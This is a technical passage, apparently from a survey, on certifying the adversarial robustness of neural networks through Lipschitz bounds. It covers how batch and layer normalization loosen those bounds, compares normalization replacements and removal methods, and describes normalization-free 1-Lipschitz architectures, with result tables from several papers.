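A certificate compares every changed input with one fixed original, which allows a slightly better bound. If s and s′ are the divisors at the two inputs, the outputs differ by at most 2‖Δx‖/(s + s′). This follows because appending √(nε) to Px gives a vector of length √n·s, which LN's division by s rescales to length √n. When two vectors are rescaled to length 1, the distance between them becomes at most twice their original distance divided by the sum of their original lengths. For the change of length 5, this bound is 5.5, compared with 6.1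 from the local constant.

### Carrying the local bound through a network

To use these local constants, a certificate needs σ at the original input of every LN layer, which an ordinary run of the network provides, and a proven bound on how far that layer's input can move when the network's input changes by up to the certified radius. Finding no low variances among the test images does not prove this bound. In a transformer, the bound must also hold for each token separately.

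The Lipschitz constants now depend on the radius, so the certified radius can't be calculated directly from them. Instead, a certifier can choose a radius, propagate the resulting bound through the layers and check whether the margin exceeds √2 times the bound this gives on the change in the scores. It can then search for the largest radius that passes.

Overestimates compound in this calculation because a larger limit on the movement lowers the guaranteed σ at the next LN layer, which raises that layer's factor and therefore the limit after it. Suppose a network has five LN layers of width 768, each followed by a layer with Lipschitz constant 2, and the original input has σ = 1 at every LN layer.

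| LN layer | Possible movement, starting from 0.5 | LN factor | Possible movement, starting from 1 | LN factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.0 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.04 | 2.1 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.08 | 4.5 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 1.20 | 10.7 | 1.63 |
| 5 | 11.0 | 1.66 | 34.9 | 316 |

Doubling the radius from 0.5 to 1 raises the factor at the fifth layer from 1.66 to 316. This happens even if no actual input change brings the variance near zero, because the calculation uses the worst case at every layer.

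Than's argument that normalization reduces a network's Lipschitz constant exponentially depends on the same condition. For LN, the variance would have to exceed 1 at every LN layer for every input in the region. The minimum variance over the whole input space is zero, so the condition fails there.

### What can be folded

Unlike frozen BN, LN can't fold completely into an adjacent layer, because its divisor depends on the input and no fixed weight matrix can reproduce that. The centering can merge into a preceding affine layer, and the gain and shift into a following one. The remaining step divides the centered vector z by √(‖z‖²/n + ε), and its Lipschitz constant is still 1/√ε.

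The division doesn't affect the prediction if the shift is zero and LN is followed by a plain chain of ReLU layers without biases. Yang and colleagues point out that such layers are homogeneous, which means that multiplying their input by a positive number multiplies their output by the same number. Dividing by s therefore divides every class score by s, so the ranking of the classes doesn't change. A certifier can then omit the division and certify the network without it. This argument doesn't cover ordinary transformers, because biases, skip connections and softmax attention all break it.

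RMS normalization has the same global constant as LN. Its divisor is √(‖x‖²/n + ε), which is smallest at the zero vector and larger at other constant vectors. For example, (5, 5, 5) has zero variance, but RMS normalization divides it by about 5. The mean square equals the variance plus the squared mean, so for the same input and r, RMS normalization never has the larger local constant. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* also calls the layer at least as robust as LN, but this refers to training from unusual initial weights. When the initial weights were centered on 0.2 instead of zero, a translation network became very unstable with LN and less so with RMS normalization.

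### How transformer verifiers handle the division

Most transformer verifiers follow a region of inputs through the network and compute upper and lower bounds on each intermediate value, rather than multiplying Lipschitz constants. They still have to bound the division in layer normalization.

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presented the first such verifier, which encloses each intermediate value between two linear functions of earlier values. Quotients are harder to enclose than products because the tightest point may lie inside the region rather than at a corner. Shi and colleagues therefore bound the reciprocal 1/y first and then the product x · (1/y).

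For LN, the difficulty is the lower bound on σ. The variance is a sum of squared deviations. If a deviation is between 0.1 and 0.5, its square is at least 0.01, but if the range includes zero, the best linear lower bound on the square is zero. When the ranges of most features include zero, the lower bound on σ falls towards √ε and the upper bound on the quotient becomes very large.

This can happen even when σ can't get small. A change of length 5 can move any single feature by almost 5, so nearly every deviation could reach zero on its own. They can't all reach zero together, and the Euclidean argument above still guarantees that σ is at least 0.82. Bounding the deviation and the reciprocal separately also ignores how they depend on each other. At a width of 256, no standardized feature can exceed 16, but multiplying a deviation bound of 1 by a reciprocal bound of 316 gives a bound of 316.

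Shi and colleagues avoided the problem by removing the division but keeping the centering, gain and shift. To measure the effect, they trained small transformers to classify reviews as positive or negative and certified changes to one word's embedding, the vector that represents it. They averaged the certified radius over ten test sentences and the positions in each. They also searched the vocabulary for the closest replacement word that changed the answer. The distance to that word is an upper limit on any valid radius. The table shows the results for Yelp reviews.

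| Layers | Normalization | Accuracy | Average certified radius | Average distance to the closest word that changes the answer | Radius as a share of that distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard LN | 91.7% | 0.019 | 15.4 | 0.13% |
| 1 | Centering only | 91.5% | 0.483 | 1.0 | 48% |
| 1 | None | 91.4% | 0.447 | 0.9 | 49% |
| 2 | Standard LN | 92.0% | 0.002 | 15.5 | 0.016% |
| 2 | Centering only | 91.5% | 0.149 | 1.1 | 14% |
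| 2 | None | 91.5% | 0.154 | 1.0 | 15% |

The last column gives the fairest comparison. With standard LN, the closest harmful word is about 15 times as far away, probably because an LN layer directly after the embeddings makes their overall scale almost irrelevant. Removing the division raised the certified share several hundredfold and lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point. On SST, a collection of film reviews, the two-layer models without the division were one percentage point more accurate than the one with standard LN.

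LN mainly reduced what the verifier could prove, since the certified radii were tiny compared with the distances to known errors. The results don't mean that networks with LN are much easier to attack. The tests covered only small models trained from scratch, and Shi and colleagues considered large pretrained models too hard to verify tightly. Even without the division, bounds loosened with depth, and in three-layer Yelp models with centering only, the average radius fell to 0.072, or 7% of the distance to the closest harmful word.

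*Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) formulates verification exactly, as an optimization problem with linear and quadratic constraints and binary variables. Quadratic constraints can express a quotient q = z/s exactly, as q · s = z, but they take a lot of computation to solve. The paper compares quadratic LN, linearized LN and no LN on a lane-departure warning task. Even with linearized LN and only the last token allowed to change, a one-layer transformer needed about 4,000 linear constraints, 700 quadratic constraints and 2,500 binary variables.

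*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) searches for the largest perturbation under which a transformer provably keeps its answer, which could rule out attacks that swap words for synonyms. Its transformers add and normalize after each main operation. Whether normalizing includes division by the standard deviation matters when comparing such results, because the main experiments of Shi and colleagues leave the division out.

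### Removing the division from trained transformers

Another approach is to train a transformer with LN and then replace the divisor with a fixed number. This makes LN affine, so it folds into the adjacent linear layers like frozen BN. The fixed number approximates the original divisor well only if σ is similar for all tokens.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removes layer normalization (LN) from language models up to GPT-2 XL. After initial fine-tuning, the method removes the LN before the feed-forward part of the first layer, fine-tunes for a set number of steps, and moves on to the next layer. It later removes the LNs before attention and at the end of the network. An extra loss term keeps σ similar across token positions, because large differences can destabilize fine-tuning once LN is gone. The target is the average σ, excluding the first token and end-of-text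 markers.

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) used this kind of removal to prepare a model for verification. The model was about the size of the smallest GPT-2 but had piecewise-linear activation functions and a piecewise-linear alternative to softmax. Removing all 25 LN layers over 5,000 training steps raised its loss on web text from 3.1969 to 3.2056. Using a piecewise-linear substitute for LN from the start of training raised the loss considerably more.

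The substitute also made robustness harder to prove. In a small model that used it, the verifier could not determine whether the model was robust on 64 of 128 inputs in each of two tasks, because the perturbation could cross from one linear piece to another. The verifier found no actual errors, and a matching model without normalization passed on every input.

In the large model, Somani verified a small circuit that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. Without a final LN, the scores are an affine function of the last layer's activations, so the exact radius in the maximum norm is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute differences between the two tokens' weight vectors. The smallest radius over 1,280 fixed prompts was 0.015. This guarantee is much narrower than a certificate for a whole language model, because it covers changes to the last layer's activations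 but not to the prompt, and it applies to a circuit that Somani had partly rebuilt for the purpose.

Removing LN also creates a problem for certification. Kim and colleagues proved that standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs are unbounded. If one token's vector is zero and the others are widely spread, a small change to that token can shift its attention sharply, and the effect grows with the variance of the others. LN before attention limits the length of every input vector to roughly √n times the largest gain, and attention on bounded inputs has a finite constant, although it may be large. Certifying a transformer without LN requires another limit on these vectors or a form of attention that is Lipschitz for all inputs.

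## Normalization layers with a bounded constant

A designer can keep part of the effect of normalization by capping the largest BN factor, subtracting means without dividing, or replacing the divisor in LN with a fixed number after training. Each change gives the layer a finite Lipschitz constant that is easy to compute, but the layer then either shrinks its useful channels along with the one that has the largest factor or stops rescaling channels altogether.

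### Limiting the gains of batch normalization

The BN factor of a channel is |γ|/√(v + ε), so training can hold it below a chosen limit λ by reducing the gain. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* does this with a projection, a correction that follows every training step:

1. Update the weights and gains in the usual way.
2. Compute the constant L of each BN layer, which is its largest BN factor.
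3. If L exceeds λ, multiply every gain in that layer by λ/L.

The method treats weight matrices in the same way, using the spectral norm (or another matrix norm) as L. For BN it uses the running variances, because the variance of a single batch is noisy. The network also uses these variances at inference, so the limit applies to the function that a certificate covers. However, if the running variances change after the last projection, a factor can exceed λ. If each update moves the running variance a tenth of the way to the new batch's value, one update can lower the variance by at most 10% and raise a factor by at most 5.4%. Over 20 BN layers, this could multiply the product bound by 2.9. Projecting once more after the variances are final brings the factors back within the limit.

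In a plain chain of d constrained layers, the product bound is at most λᵈ. Ten convolutions and ten BN layers with λ = 1.5 give a bound of 3,325, so a useful certificate needs λ close to 1. Residual blocks are harder to control because the skip connection adds 1 to the bound. A block with two convolutions and two BN layers has a bound of 1 + λ⁴, which is 2 even when λ = 1.

A limit of 1 can also make a network too rigid. In one non-image test in the paper, networks with two hidden layers were trained on a slow sine wave with a small, fast ripple. With λ = 1, they missed even the slow wave, although the sine function has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

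The projection shrinks all gains in the same proportion, even in channels already within the limit. Suppose a layer has two channels with gain 1 and running variances of 1 and 0.0001, so its BN factors are 1 and 95. With λ = 1, the projection changes them to 0.0105 and 1. Capping each factor separately would leave the first at 1 and reduce the second to 1, giving the layer the same constant. Both corrected layers are at a distance of 94 from the original in the spectral norm, so the projection doesn't keep the layer any closer to the original. Later training steps can raise the first channel's gain without breaking the limit, but the projection will shrink it again whenever the second channel's factor exceeds 1.

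Limiting BN and the convolution separately also rules out some harmless layers, as the section on folding showed. The paper's goal was better accuracy on new images, and the constraint did improve it in networks with BN. The paper did not measure certified radii.

### Dividing by the largest factor

In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) first considered a stricter layer. They removed BN's learned gains and shifts and divided its output by its largest scaling factor, which makes its Lipschitz constant exactly 1. As mentioned earlier, networks with this layer tended to diverge or fail to train, so they concluded that training needs the scale that BN introduces.

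The two-channel example suggests why. Dividing both factors by 95 leaves the second channel unchanged, with a standard deviation of 0.01, but reduces the first channel's standard deviation from 1 to 0.0105. In general, this layer reduces every channel's standard deviation to roughly that of the channel that varies least. The shrinkage accumulates with depth. If one channel in each of four successive layers varies a third as much as the others, the main signal becomes about 80 times smaller, and linear layers with a spectral norm of 1 cannot enlarge it again.

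Srinivas and colleagues therefore relaxed the constraint. If L is the largest BN factor and λ the limit, the relaxed layer computes

BN(x) · min(1, λ/L).

This is the same rescaling as in the projection above, but each layer learns its own limit λ. The training objective penalizes the sum of the logarithms of these limits. This sum is the logarithm of their product, so the penalty acts directly on BN's contribution to the product bound. Penalizing the product itself would be harder because it grows exponentially with the number of layers.

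The paper describes the relaxed layer as equivalent to keeping the running standard deviation above 1/λ. Both methods give the same constant, but they produce different layers if the 1/λ minimum applies to each channel separately. With λ = 10, the formula changes the factors of two channels from 1 and 95 to 0.105 and 10. Raising the second channel's standard deviation to 0.1 instead gives 1 and 10. The published code follows the formula and rescales all channels.

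To see the effect of each change, Srinivas and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The gradient in the table is of the loss with respect to the image, averaged over test images.

| Change to the network | Accuracy | Average gradient norm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.42% | 19.7 |
| Convolutions with spectral norm 1 | 77.55% | 23.9 |
| BN with learned limits | 77.33% | 20.9 |
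| Both, with a smoother activation function | 77.30% | 22.0 |

The learned limits barely reduced accuracy, but they did not make the loss less sensitive to the image. When only BN is limited, the convolutions can offset the limit, just as BN can undo limits on the convolutions. Larger convolution weights raise the variances and lower the BN factors without changing the network's function. Constraining both keeps the product bound finite and under control, but a weak penalty may leave the learned limits well above 1.

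Under attacks of length 0.1, the network with all three changes classified 39.7% of images correctly, compared with 37.6% for the ordinary network. Penalizing the gradient norm directly raised accuracy to 61.1% by itself and to 63.4% when combined with the three changes. The gradient penalty therefore accounted for most of the improvement. These figures do not establish any certified radius.

### Centering without division

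A layer that subtracts a mean without dividing by a standard deviation cannot amplify a change in its input. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library for 1-Lipschitz networks that offers two such layers, BatchCentering and LayerCentering, in place of BN.

At inference, BatchCentering subtracts a stored mean μ from each channel. This is a translation, and the mean cancels in the difference between two outputs:

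(x − μ) − (x′ − μ) = x − x′.

The subtraction preserves all distances, so the Lipschitz constant of BatchCentering is exactly 1. The bias of the next layer can absorb the subtraction, so a network with ordinary biases could compute the same function as a trained network with BatchCentering, apart from edge effects with zero padding. Any benefit of BatchCentering must therefore come from easier training.

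LayerCentering, in the usual sense of layer normalization, subtracts each vector's own mean. This is the matrix P from the previous section, which splits a vector into its mean and its deviations and keeps only the deviations. The two parts are perpendicular, so Pythagoras' theorem applies. If two inputs with n features have means m and m′, then

‖Px − Px′‖² = ‖x − x′‖² − n(m − m′)².

The layer removes only the vector's mean, and its outputs are never further apart than its inputs. Two inputs with equal means stay the same distance apart, so the Lipschitz constant is again exactly 1 for any width of at least two.

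Boissin and colleagues state that both layers subtract running means and preserve the norms of the features at inference. With a stored mean, LayerCentering would also be a translation and still have constant 1. A translation preserves the distances between vectors, and a certificate depends only on those distances, but it can change the vectors' lengths. For example, subtracting a stored mean of (2, 2) from (3, 1) gives (1, −1), which reduces the length from 3.16 to 1.41.

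Centering alone does not rescale the channels, so if their standard deviations are 1 and 0.01, the network has to work with that imbalance. Orthogonal layers help somewhat, because a square orthogonal matrix preserves the total variance over all channels. This keeps the signal as a whole from fading or exploding in the linear layers, but individual channels can still be weak.

There is little evidence on how much centering helps such networks train. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025), which introduced the library's default convolution, trained its classifiers with neither BN nor LN. It compared ways of constructing the convolutions, not the effect of centering. In Shi and colleagues' one- and two-layer review classifiers, accuracy with centering was within 0.1 percentage points of accuracy without normalization.

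### CenterNorm and guarantees at initialization

Qi and colleagues found a larger effect in image transformers. Their replacement for LN, CenterNorm, subtracts the vector's own mean μ and keeps a learned gain and shift:

CN(x)ⱼ = γⱼ · n/(n − 1) · (xⱼ − μ) + βⱼ.

With gain 1, the layer's Lipschitz constant is n/(n − 1), or 1.0013 at width 768. The paper adds this factor to compensate for the contraction that centering causes. But centering removes one direction and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged, so the factor cannot restore the lost direction and only stretches the others.

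Qi and colleagues then treat the constant as 1, which is a reasonable approximation for stable training. Rounding down is not valid in a certificate, however. Fifty CenterNorm layers of width 64 have a combined factor of (64/63)⁵⁰ = 2.2, so ignoring it could make a certified radius 2.2 times too large. Removing the factor from the layer itself would make the constant exactly 1.

The paper reports training small versions of its transformer on ImageNet for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), without the usual gradual increase in learning rate at the start. With LN, training did not converge. Without normalization the network reached 80.3% accuracy, and with CenterNorm it reached 81.6%. The 1.3-point improvement may not come from centering alone, because CenterNorm also has learned gains and shifts.

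Qi and colleagues describe CenterNorm as Lipschitz continuous at initialization, when all gains are 1. It is an affine map, so it remains Lipschitz afterwards, but its constant can grow to as much as max |γⱼ| · n/(n − 1). If the largest gain in each of 24 layers rises to 1.5, the product of these bounds is about 17,000. A certificate has to cover the trained network, so it cannot rely on the constant at initialization.

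The same difficulty affects the paper's bound for the whole transformer. At initialization, the linear layers have a spectral norm of 1, and each residual block multiplies its branch by a small weight α. If α is 1 divided by the number of blocks, the network's Lipschitz constant is at most e^κ, where κ is the largest Lipschitz constant of any branch. Training then changes the matrices, the gains and α.

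Even the starting values of α in the experiments do not meet this condition. The small transformer has at least 25 residual blocks, so α should be at most 0.04, but the best result came from starting α at 0.2. If every branch had constant 1, the bound would be 1.2²⁵ ≈ 95 instead of e ≈ 2.7. The attention branches can have much larger constants, because their bound includes 1/√ε.

Qi and colleagues point out that one could keep the scaling parameters within a fixed range throughout training. A guarantee on the trained network would also require such a constraint on the weight matrices. Alternatively, a certifier could ignore the initialization and compute the constants from the final parameters, but nothing would ensure that these constants are small.

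### Replacing the divisor of layer normalization after training

The previous section introduced a further option, which is to fix LN's divisor after training. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* replaces each LN layer in GPT-2 with

γⱼ · (xⱼ − μ) / s + βⱼ,

where μ is still the vector's own mean but s is a fixed number. The method sets s to the average standard deviation over all tokens in a batch and freezes it when it removes the layer. For the two larger models, it smooths this average over several batches. The new layer is affine, with a Lipschitz constant of at most max |γⱼ|/s. If s = 1 and all gains are 1, a token with a standard deviation of 0.01 now has a factor of 1 instead of 95.

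The method removes the LN layers one by one because removing them all at once damages the model beyond repair. It also splits the LN before attention into two parts, one for the queries and keys (which determine where each token attends) and one for the values (which carry the information). Removing these parts separately makes fine-tuning more stable.

In ordinary GPT-2 models, the first token's standard deviation is too large for a shared divisor. In GPT-2 Medium, the length of its vector grows from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer. In the model without LN, the length stays between about 300 and 500 in all layers.

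The table compares models without LN to models that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept LN. The loss is the average negative log probability that the model assigns to the correct next token, so lower is better.

| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Loss with LN | Loss without LN | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 300 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 500 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
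| GPT-2 Large | 600 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

An increase of 0.025 means that the typical probability of the correct token falls by about 2.5%. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. The figures come from web text like that used for fine-tuning, and the models did somewhat worse on other text. GPT-2 XL without LN had an average loss of 130 on the Pile, a broader collection, compared with 2.44 for the original model. The median loss was 1.09, compared with 1.01, so almost all of the increase came from a few sequences on which the model made extremely confident errors. These sequences contained tokens that did not occur in the fine-tuning text. The failures may occur because LN limits the length of every vector it outputs, whereas division by a fixed number lets unusually large vectors through.

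*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) varies the procedure by gradually lowering a shared gate to zero to fade out the LN layers in GPT-2. It also ties the size of the activations before the final scores to a fixed target, because a target computed from each batch does not fix their absolute scale. In Somani's removal experiment, described earlier, results on a set of Wikipedia articles even improved, but this was a single run, and the extra training may account for part of the improvement.

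A finite constant for the former LN layers is not enough to certify the model, because LN also bounded the inputs to GPT-2's dot-product attention, as the previous section explained. A certifier would first have to prove a new bound on those inputs.

### One input through each layer

In this example, a layer has three channels with running means of 0 and running variances of 1, 1 and 0.0001. The input is (1, −1, 0.01), so each value is one standard deviation from its channel's mean. All gains start at 1, all shifts are 0 and ε = 0.00001. The modified LN uses a fixed divisor of 0.5.

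| Layer | Output | Lipschitz constant | First output divided by the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BN | 1.0, −1.0, 0.95 | 95 | 0.010 |
| BN after projection, limit 1 | 0.010, −0.010, 0.010 | 1 | 0.010 |
| BN with a learned limit of 10 | 0.10, −0.10, 0.10 | 10 | 0.010 |
| BatchCentering | 1.0, −1.0, 0.010 | 1 | 1.0 |
| LayerCentering | 1.0, −1.0, 0.0067 | 1 | 1.0 |
| CenterNorm | 1.5, −1.5, 0.010 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
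| LN with a fixed divisor | 2.0, −2.0, 0.013 | 2 | 1.0 |

No layer can make the third channel strong without a large Lipschitz constant, because a layer with constant L can turn a difference of 0.01 between two inputs into a difference of at most 0.01 · L. Projection and learned limits keep the three channels equally strong by weakening the first two, while centering keeps the first two at full strength and leaves the third weak.

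The last column matters more for a certificate than the constant alone. Capping the BN layer of a trained network reduces the layer's constant from 95 to 1, but it also makes all three outputs 95 times smaller. If the later layers are ReLU layers without biases, the margin shrinks by the same factor and the certified radius does not change. The cap can increase the radius only if the network is trained with it and learns to rely less on the third channel.

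## Certifiable architectures without normalization

The strongest Lipschitz-certified image classifiers use neither BN nor LN. Their weight norms must still be limited, and without normalization they need another way to keep signals at a workable scale during training. 1-Lipschitz networks do this mainly with orthogonal weights, together with gradient-preserving activation functions and a loss function that rewards margins of a chosen size.

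### Normalization-free and Lipschitz-bounded networks

A network is normalization-free if none of its layers rescales activations by their own mean or variance. It is Lipschitz-bounded if its design or training keeps a proven bound on its Lipschitz constant small. Neither property implies the other. A network with BN layers whose gains stay under a strict limit, as in the previous section, can be Lipschitz-bounded without being normalization-free. A plain stack of convolutions with unrestricted weights is normalization-free but not Lipschitz-bounded.

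One normalization-free design for residual networks scales down every branch. With K blocks, each block computes

x + g(x)/√K.

Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) took this scaling from earlier normalization-free networks for LiResNet, their certified classifier in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*. The scaling keeps typical signals stable. If g(x) has the same variance as x and is uncorrelated with it, each block multiplies the variance by 1 + 1/K, so K blocks together multiply it by less than 2.72.

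The worst case can be much larger. Even if every residual branch has a Lipschitz constant of 1 before the 1/√K scaling, the product bound for K blocks is (1 + 1/√K)^K, which is 21 for 12 blocks and 13,781 for 100. The scaling also doesn't keep the branches' constants at 1, so a network that relies on scaling alone has no useful guarantee. LiResNet has a useful guarantee because its training objective also penalizes the bound.

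Transformers can also do without normalization. In 2025, Zhu, Chen and colleagues, in *Transformers without Normalization*, replaced each LN or RMS normalization layer with Dynamic Tanh (DyT):

DyT(x)ⱼ = γⱼ · tanh(αxⱼ) + βⱼ.

The function tanh is S-shaped and takes values between −1 and 1. The learned number α is the same for all features and usually starts at 0.5. Zhu and colleagues chose tanh after plotting the outputs of trained LN layers against their inputs over many tokens. In the deeper layers, the points formed S-shaped curves that were nearly linear for about 99% of the values and flattened for the extreme ones.

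The slope of DyT is γⱼα · (1 − tanh²(αxⱼ)), which is largest in magnitude at zero. DyT's Lipschitz constant is therefore |α| · max |γⱼ|, or 0.5 at the usual starting values, compared with 316 for LN with gain 1 and the default ε. Derf, a related layer from 2026, replaces tanh with the error function and adds a learned shift to its argument. The error function has a maximum slope of 2/√π, so Derf's Lipschitz constant is 1.13 · |α| · max |γⱼ|.

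In trained networks, α ended up close to the inverse of the standard deviation of the layer's inputs. DyT thus learns roughly the factor that LN would apply to a typical token, but uses it for every token, including those with almost no variance.

Networks with DyT performed about as well as normalized ones. A standard image transformer reached 82.5% accuracy on ImageNet with DyT and 82.3% with LN, and a language model with 70 billion parameters had the same training loss with DyT as with RMS normalization. When Zhu and colleagues removed the tanh and kept only the learned scale α, training of the image transformers diverged.

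DyT does not make a transformer certifiable, because training can make α, γ and the weight matrices arbitrarily large. Like LN, DyT bounds the inputs to dot-product attention, but the Lipschitz constant of attention on those inputs still grows with attention's weight matrices.

Hu and colleagues also built image transformers entirely from Lipschitz parts, without LN. On CIFAR-10, a version with Lipschitz attention reached 56.6% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. Replacing attention with a fixed mixing of positions and simplifying the residual blocks raised this to 63.3%, still below the convolutional LiResNet's 66.9%. In 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

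### Orthogonal layers keep the scale of the signal

Giving every layer a Lipschitz constant of 1 prevents signals from growing, but they can still shrink. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, attribute this to the fact that successive layers seldom stretch the same direction most, which is also why the product bound is loose. Activations therefore lose variance in the forward pass, and gradients shrink in the backward pass. An orthogonal layer avoids both problems because it scales all directions equally.

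Suppose ten linear layers all preserve the same direction and halve all others. Two images of different classes are 8 apart, and their difference lies entirely in the halved directions. Their outputs are then 8/2¹⁰ = 0.0078 apart, but the product bound is still 1 because each layer preserves one direction.

If a 1-Lipschitz classifier follows, the difference between the two class scores can change by at most √2 · 0.0078 from one image to the other. Each certified radius is the margin divided by √2, so the radii of the two images can sum to at most 0.0078. With ten orthogonal layers instead, the outputs would be 8 apart and the radii could sum to 8.

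BN could restore the shrunken signal by doubling every channel after each layer, but that would also double each layer's constant.

| Ten layers | Distance between outputs | Product bound | Limit on the sum of the two radii | Share of the gradient that reaches the first layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 0.0078 | 1 | 0.0078 | 1/1,024 |
| Halving, then doubling by BN | 8 | 1,024 | 0.0078 | 1 |
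| Orthogonal | 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 |

The last column is for gradients in the halved directions. Batch normalization solves the training problem but does not improve the certificate, while orthogonal layers solve both problems.

Li, Haque and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, compared orthogonal convolutions with other ways of limiting a convolution's spectral norm, including dividing each kernel by its estimated norm. In the layer they examined after training, many singular values of the convolution with divided kernels had fallen towards zero, while those of the orthogonal convolution all stayed at 1. In the larger of two CIFAR-10 networks, the orthogonal version had a certified accuracy of 58.3% at radius 36/255, compared with 53.6% for the version with divided kernels.

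Training can also find nearly orthogonal weights without an explicit constraint. Prach and Lampert rescale the columns of each weight matrix by factors that guarantee a spectral norm of at most 1. This bound is tight when the columns are orthogonal. Other matrices are usually scaled down more than necessary, which shrinks the layer's output, so training tends to move the weights towards orthogonality.

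### Activation functions that preserve gradients

Orthogonal weights do not help much if the activation functions between them discard part of the signal. ReLU turns (3, −4) into (3, 0), which shortens the vector from length 5 to 3 and blocks the gradient to the second entry. MaxMin only reorders the entries in each pair, so it preserves the length of both the vector and the gradient.

Li and colleagues measured the difference by estimating the Wasserstein distance between real and generated images. This distance is the largest gap in average score that any 1-Lipschitz function can produce between the two sets, so a higher estimate means that a network uses more of the slope it is allowed. With orthogonal convolutions, the estimate was 9.91 with MaxMin and 8.28 with ReLU. With divided kernels, it was 7.39 with MaxMin and 7.06 with ReLU.

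ReLU can still be used in such networks. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region. They knew of no such result for functions with several outputs, which classifiers with many classes need.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, use a simpler function that takes the absolute value of a chosen share of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. With a share of one half, it is equivalent to MaxMin up to a rotation before and after. For a pair (a, b), the first rotation produces (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2. Taking the absolute value of the first number and rotating back gives

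(a + b + |a − b|)/2 and (a + b − |a − b|)/2,

which are the larger and smaller of the two values. A share of three quarters worked slightly better than MaxMin, with a certified accuracy of 73.2% instead of 72.7% on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255.

### Biases, initialization and residual branches

BN also centers each channel, but ordinary biases can do this too. If the inputs have mean vector m, the bias has to be −Wm. The network has to learn this value and adjust it as W changes, whereas BN and the centering layers track the mean automatically.

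BN corrects badly scaled weights at the start of training, so a network without it depends more on its initialization. Prach and Lampert use the identity to initialize layers whose input and output have the same size, and random orthogonal columns for all other layers. This makes their bound on each layer tight from the first step. This initialization was enough to train a network with 14 convolutions and 14 dense layers.

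Residual connections make ordinary deep networks easier to train, but they are awkward in a 1-Lipschitz network because the sum of two branches can have a constant of 2. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* replaces the sum with a weighted average,

(x + f(αx)) / (1 + |α|),

where f is 1-Lipschitz and α is learned. The result is 1-Lipschitz for any α, but averaging can shrink the signal. Suppose f preserves lengths and its output is perpendicular to x. With α = 1, each block reduces the signal to 71% of its length, and 16 blocks, the number in one of the paper's networks, reduce it to 1/256. With α = 0.1, about 24% remains after 16 blocks. A small branch weight therefore preserves the signal better, but each block then changes it less.

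LiResNet makes the residual branch linear, so each block computes x + Conv(x), and a MaxMin activation follows the sum. The skip connection and the convolution merge into one convolution, whose spectral norm is the block's exact Lipschitz constant. For example, if the convolution maps x to −0.5x, adding the constants of the two branches gives a bound of 1.5, while the merged layer has a constant of 0.5.

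Hu and colleagues compared three kinds of network under the same training method. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255.

| Blocks | Plain convolutions | Ordinary residual blocks | LiResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.0% | 60.3% | 65.5% |
| 12 | 59.2% | 60.0% | 66.3% |
| 18 | Did not converge | 60.1% | 66.6% |

Any function that a LiResNet block can represent can also be represented by a single convolution, so the gain over plain convolutions must come from easier training. The skip connection helps gradients pass through many blocks, which BN also helps with in ordinary networks. Ordinary residual blocks also trained at every depth, but their Lipschitz bound is looser and their certified accuracy was lower throughout.

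LipNeXt reaches this depth without skip connections by using exactly orthogonal matrices. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, its certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 22.4% with 8 blocks to 26.9% with 64, and was still 26.8% with 128.

### A loss that sets the scale of the scores

Training can lower an ordinary network's loss by scaling up all its scores, for example through the BN gains or the final weights. A 1-Lipschitz network's scores can't be scaled up this way, so the loss function has to specify how large a margin is enough. Prach and Lampert subtract an offset u from the score of the correct class, divide all scores by a temperature t, apply the cross-entropy loss, and multiply the result by t. Setting u = √2 trains the network for a certified radius of 1.

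The temperature controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between examples that have reached this margin and those that have not. With two classes, u = √2 and t = ¼, an example with a lead of 0.5 produces 97% of the maximum gradient, compared with 38% under ordinary cross-entropy. At a lead of 2.83, which certifies a radius of 2, the gradient falls to 0.3% of its maximum, compared with 6% under cross-entropy. Training therefore concentrates on examples whose margins are still too small.

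The offset also controls the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Prach and Lampert trained their smallest CIFAR-10 network with five different offsets, scaling the temperature in proportion to each.

| Radius the offset asks for | Accuracy on unchanged images | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 79.8% | 45.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| 1/4 | 77.4% | 63.0% | 33.0% | 2.5% |
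| 1 | 70.4% | 62.6% | 47.9% | 22.2% |
| 4 | 59.8% | 55.5% | 46.5% | 30.8% |
| 16 | 48.2% | 45.2% | 39.4% | 28.6% |

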